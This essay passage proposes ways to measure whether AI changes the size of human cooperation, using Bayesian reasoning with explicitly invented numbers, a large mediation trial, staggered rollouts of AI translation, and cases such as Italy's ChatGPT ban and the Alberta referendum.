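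Taxes and soldiers are only indirect signs of whose support a ruler needs. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose measuring decisive coalitions, the sets of decision-makers who together can settle a matter. They would track how small these coalitions can be and who belongs to them.

Suppose a housing committee of five people decides by majority, so that ten different coalitions of three can settle a case. If AI systems take over two of the seats, people still hold a majority, and settling a case still takes at least three members. But in three of the ten coalitions, only one member is human.

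Moon and Boudreaux say that nobody has a widely accepted measure of this kind yet. The website *Tracking AI Influence* already gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and the state. But to distinguish the outcomes, someone also has to say in advance which way each indicator would move under each outcome.

### Why some evidence settles little

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much an observation should change our minds. We multiply the starting probability of each outcome by the chance of seeing the observation if that outcome were true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

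All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose exactly one of the four outcomes will come to describe the largest political groups, and each starts at 25%. Consider three possible observations:

- The use of AI translation doubles.
- A verified treaty covering half of humanity lasts ten years.
- A state stays in power for ten years after its tax base and army stop depending on its citizens.

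| | Groups grow | Groups divide | Few people inside | Groups people no longer need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that translation doubles | 95% | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Probability of the outcome afterwards | 26% | 24% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of the treaty | 30% | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of the outcome afterwards | 58% | 4% | 19% | 19% |
| Chance of the independent state | 2% | 5% | 30% | 30% |
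| Probability of the outcome afterwards | 3% | 7% | 45% | 45% |

Each calculation starts again from 25%. For the treaty, 25% times 30% is 7.5%. The four such products add up to 13%, and 7.5 divided by 13 is 58%.

Wider use of AI translation would barely help tell the outcomes apart because it is likely under all of them. Observing it multiplies the odds that groups grow, rather than become unneeded, by only 1.06. It would take 43 independent findings that weak to turn even odds into ten to one, and reports of wider AI translation use are not independent of one another.

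A large treaty would be much stronger evidence, but it probably won't happen even if groups grow. Many years without one would therefore lower the probability that groups grow only from 25% to 20%.

For the test to be useful, the independent state must be one that used to rely on its people's work for income and stopped doing so without finding oil. *Position* gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples of states that earn most of their income from oil. If such states counted, something very close to the observation would already be true without AI and would be likely under every outcome.

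People will also disagree about the chances in the table. Someone might think that governments which no longer needed their citizens would still sign treaties to control each other's machines. If she gave the treaty a 25% chance in that case, seeing it would raise the probability of growing groups to only 45%. It would help if forecasters wrote down such numbers before the event, since it is easy to decide afterwards that your own theory predicted it.

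### A trial with up to 5,000 people

No existing trial of AI mediation has required a real sacrifice from a large group. A better trial would use groups of 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 strangers. Researchers would give half the members $20 each and the other half $60, and double whatever members paid into a common fund.

Each group would first have to agree on how to share the fund. Equal shares would suit members who started with $20, but those who started with $60 would do better with shares in proportion to starting money. Half the groups would have an AI mediator and the rest would have human mediators, who could split them into smaller tables where necessary. Any member could also let an AI agent bargain and pay on her behalf.

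The members would then pay in four monthly instalments, and each could privately stop at any time. Half of the groups with each kind of mediator would lock the money in an account once most members had agreed. If the groups with an AI mediator reached better agreements but kept them only when the money was locked, the AI would have made bargaining easier without solving the commitment problem. After two months, members could also leave and set up smaller groups with their own funds.

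Group size affects the temptation to cheat as well as the difficulty of agreeing. If the proceeds are split equally, a member of a group of five who pays in $1 gets 40 cents back. In a group of 5,000, she gets back 0.04 cents. Payments would therefore probably fall as groups grew, even with a perfect mediator, so the useful comparison is between AI and human mediators at the same group size.

In a final stage, the researchers would give everyone new money and offer an AI service that earned each person as much as full cooperation would, without anyone else's help. A month later, they would withdraw the service and see whether people went back to cooperating.

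The trial would need 200,000 people, with ten groups of 5,000 for each of the four combinations of mediator and account. It would also need $8 million in starting money, plus another $8 million if everyone paid. Even then, if payment rates usually varied by about 10 percentage points between groups, the difference between any two combinations would be uncertain by about 9 points either way. Success with 5,000 people also wouldn't show that the same method would work for 50 million.

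### When access to AI starts or stops

The second study would extend the eBay research on translation, which looked at purchases, to lasting cooperation. Suppose a freelancing website added live AI translation for a few language pairs at a time, in random order. Researchers could compare the pairs that had the tool with those still waiting for it, since both groups would face much the same recessions and wars.

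They would count partnerships, meaning pairs of people who had completed at least two jobs together that year. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that partnerships between Portuguese and Japanese speakers rose from 1,000 to 1,400, while those between speakers of an otherwise similar pair of languages still waiting for the tool rose from 1,000 to 1,150. They would attribute 250 of the new partnerships to the tool.

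But if the same people had given up 250 partners who spoke their own language, they would have replaced partners without gaining any overall. Researchers would need to count everyone's partners, including those in languages without the tool. Some Japanese freelancers might drop Spanish clients, whose language lacks the tool, for Portuguese ones, whose language has it. Counting only the Portuguese clients would make the tool look more effective than it was.

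Interruptions to AI services could show whether people can still manage without them. In spring 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered a temporary stop to ChatGPT, which was unavailable there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, as people found ways around the block. A longer failure of AI agents that nobody could get around would be a better test.

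The outcomes predict different results in the two studies:

| Outcome | Mediation trial | Access to translation or agents |
|---|---|---|
| Groups grow | The AI's advantage over human mediators grows with size, and groups of 5,000 keep paying | People gain foreign partners and keep most of their old ones |
| Groups divide | Small groups keep paying, but large ones break up, more often with AI | People gain partners on their own side and lose partners outside it |
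| Few people inside | Payments continue, but agents make nearly all the decisions | Deals increase while fewer people work on each, and an interruption stops the work |
| Groups people no longer need | Groups of 5,000 pay, stop when the AI service arrives and start again when it goes | Partnerships increase, then fall as AI does the work, and an interruption brings people back together |

### Slow borders and geopolitics

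Neither study can show whether AI changes borders, and the historical record will take a long time to do so. Suppose an average of two states break up per decade without AI, and AI doubles that to four. Even without AI, four or more would break up in about one decade out of seven by chance. Real breakups also tend to come in clusters, as when the Soviet Union became 15 countries, which makes a change in the rate even harder to detect.

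Votes on independence are more common than new borders. In October 2026, Albertans voted on whether to begin a process that could lead to a referendum on leaving Canada. About 76% chose to remain, according to the unofficial count in NetNewsLedger's *Alberta Referendum Results* (2026). But 59% wanted more provincial control over immigration, and 52% wanted provincial laws to take priority in some conflicts with federal ones. The 52% figure is based on fewer than a quarter as many counted votes as the separation result, so it might well change.

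It isn't obvious whether such a result counts as division. Devolution, which gives regions more power within a country, could be a step towards leaving it, or it could keep the country together by reducing the number of policies that people who disagree have to share. Researchers would have to follow regions for decades to see which happened more often.

The vote also shows how hard it is to isolate any effect of AI. KJZZ's *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026) describes how President Trump's trade war and threats to annex Canada rallied people around their country. Khaleej Times' *Alberta rejects independence bid as more than 76% vote to remain* (2026) reports that separatist leaders met officials at the US State Department and got advice from Republican operatives. With American pressure pushing in both directions, and anger over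 oil policy as well, nobody could have detected a two-point shift caused by AI.

Comparing many regions would help, especially if they got AI tools at different times for reasons unrelated to politics. But the data often arrive late. Our World in Data's global series on armed forces, last updated in February 2026, stops in 2020, before ChatGPT was released, and some of its figures are rough estimates.

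### Working out how many people could cooperate

A group's actual size can be far below its feasible size. Poland had 99,000 soldiers in 2014 and 216,000 in 2024. It could presumably have had a larger army in 2014, but it saw less need for one before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Researchers can estimate the limit by changing people's reasons to cooperate while leaving their tools alone. Suppose in the mediation trial, groups of 50 keep their agreements with an average of $40 at stake, but groups of 500 don't. The researchers could raise the average to $400. If groups of 500 then succeed, they were able to cooperate all along but lacked a good enough reason. If they still fail at $400 but succeed at the same stakes with a better mediator, the mediator has probably raised the feasible size.

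Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because a group of 5,000 that fails might have succeeded with another month or a different voting rule. So it is easier to show that AI has raised the limit on group size than that it has lowered it. The best evidence of a lower limit would be the failure of a group that had cooperated before and had a strong reason to do so again.

### Gains that may not last

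An early increase in cooperation could reverse once AI can do the cooperators' work. A two-year study of translation might find thousands of new partnerships between designers and factories but end before the factories start using AI designers. Researchers would have to keep counting partnerships for several years after AI agents became good enough to replace one of the partners.

*The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) suggests where gains might last longest. It argues that people sometimes discover what they want only by working on it together, and that human participation may then remain necessary even if AI becomes very capable. Neighbours planning a park, for example, may not know what they want until they have argued about it. Once an aim is clear and stable, as with an order for 1,000 identical bolts, automation can increasingly take over the work.

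If this is right, partnerships with fixed aims should disappear first, so researchers could record the two types separately from the start. But the argument is about people working with AI, and one person can also work out what they want by talking to a chatbot. The argument therefore gives a much weaker reason to keep thousands of people involved than to keep one. The park is different because the neighbours have to share it, so one neighbour's conversation with a chatbot can't settle what the others will accept.
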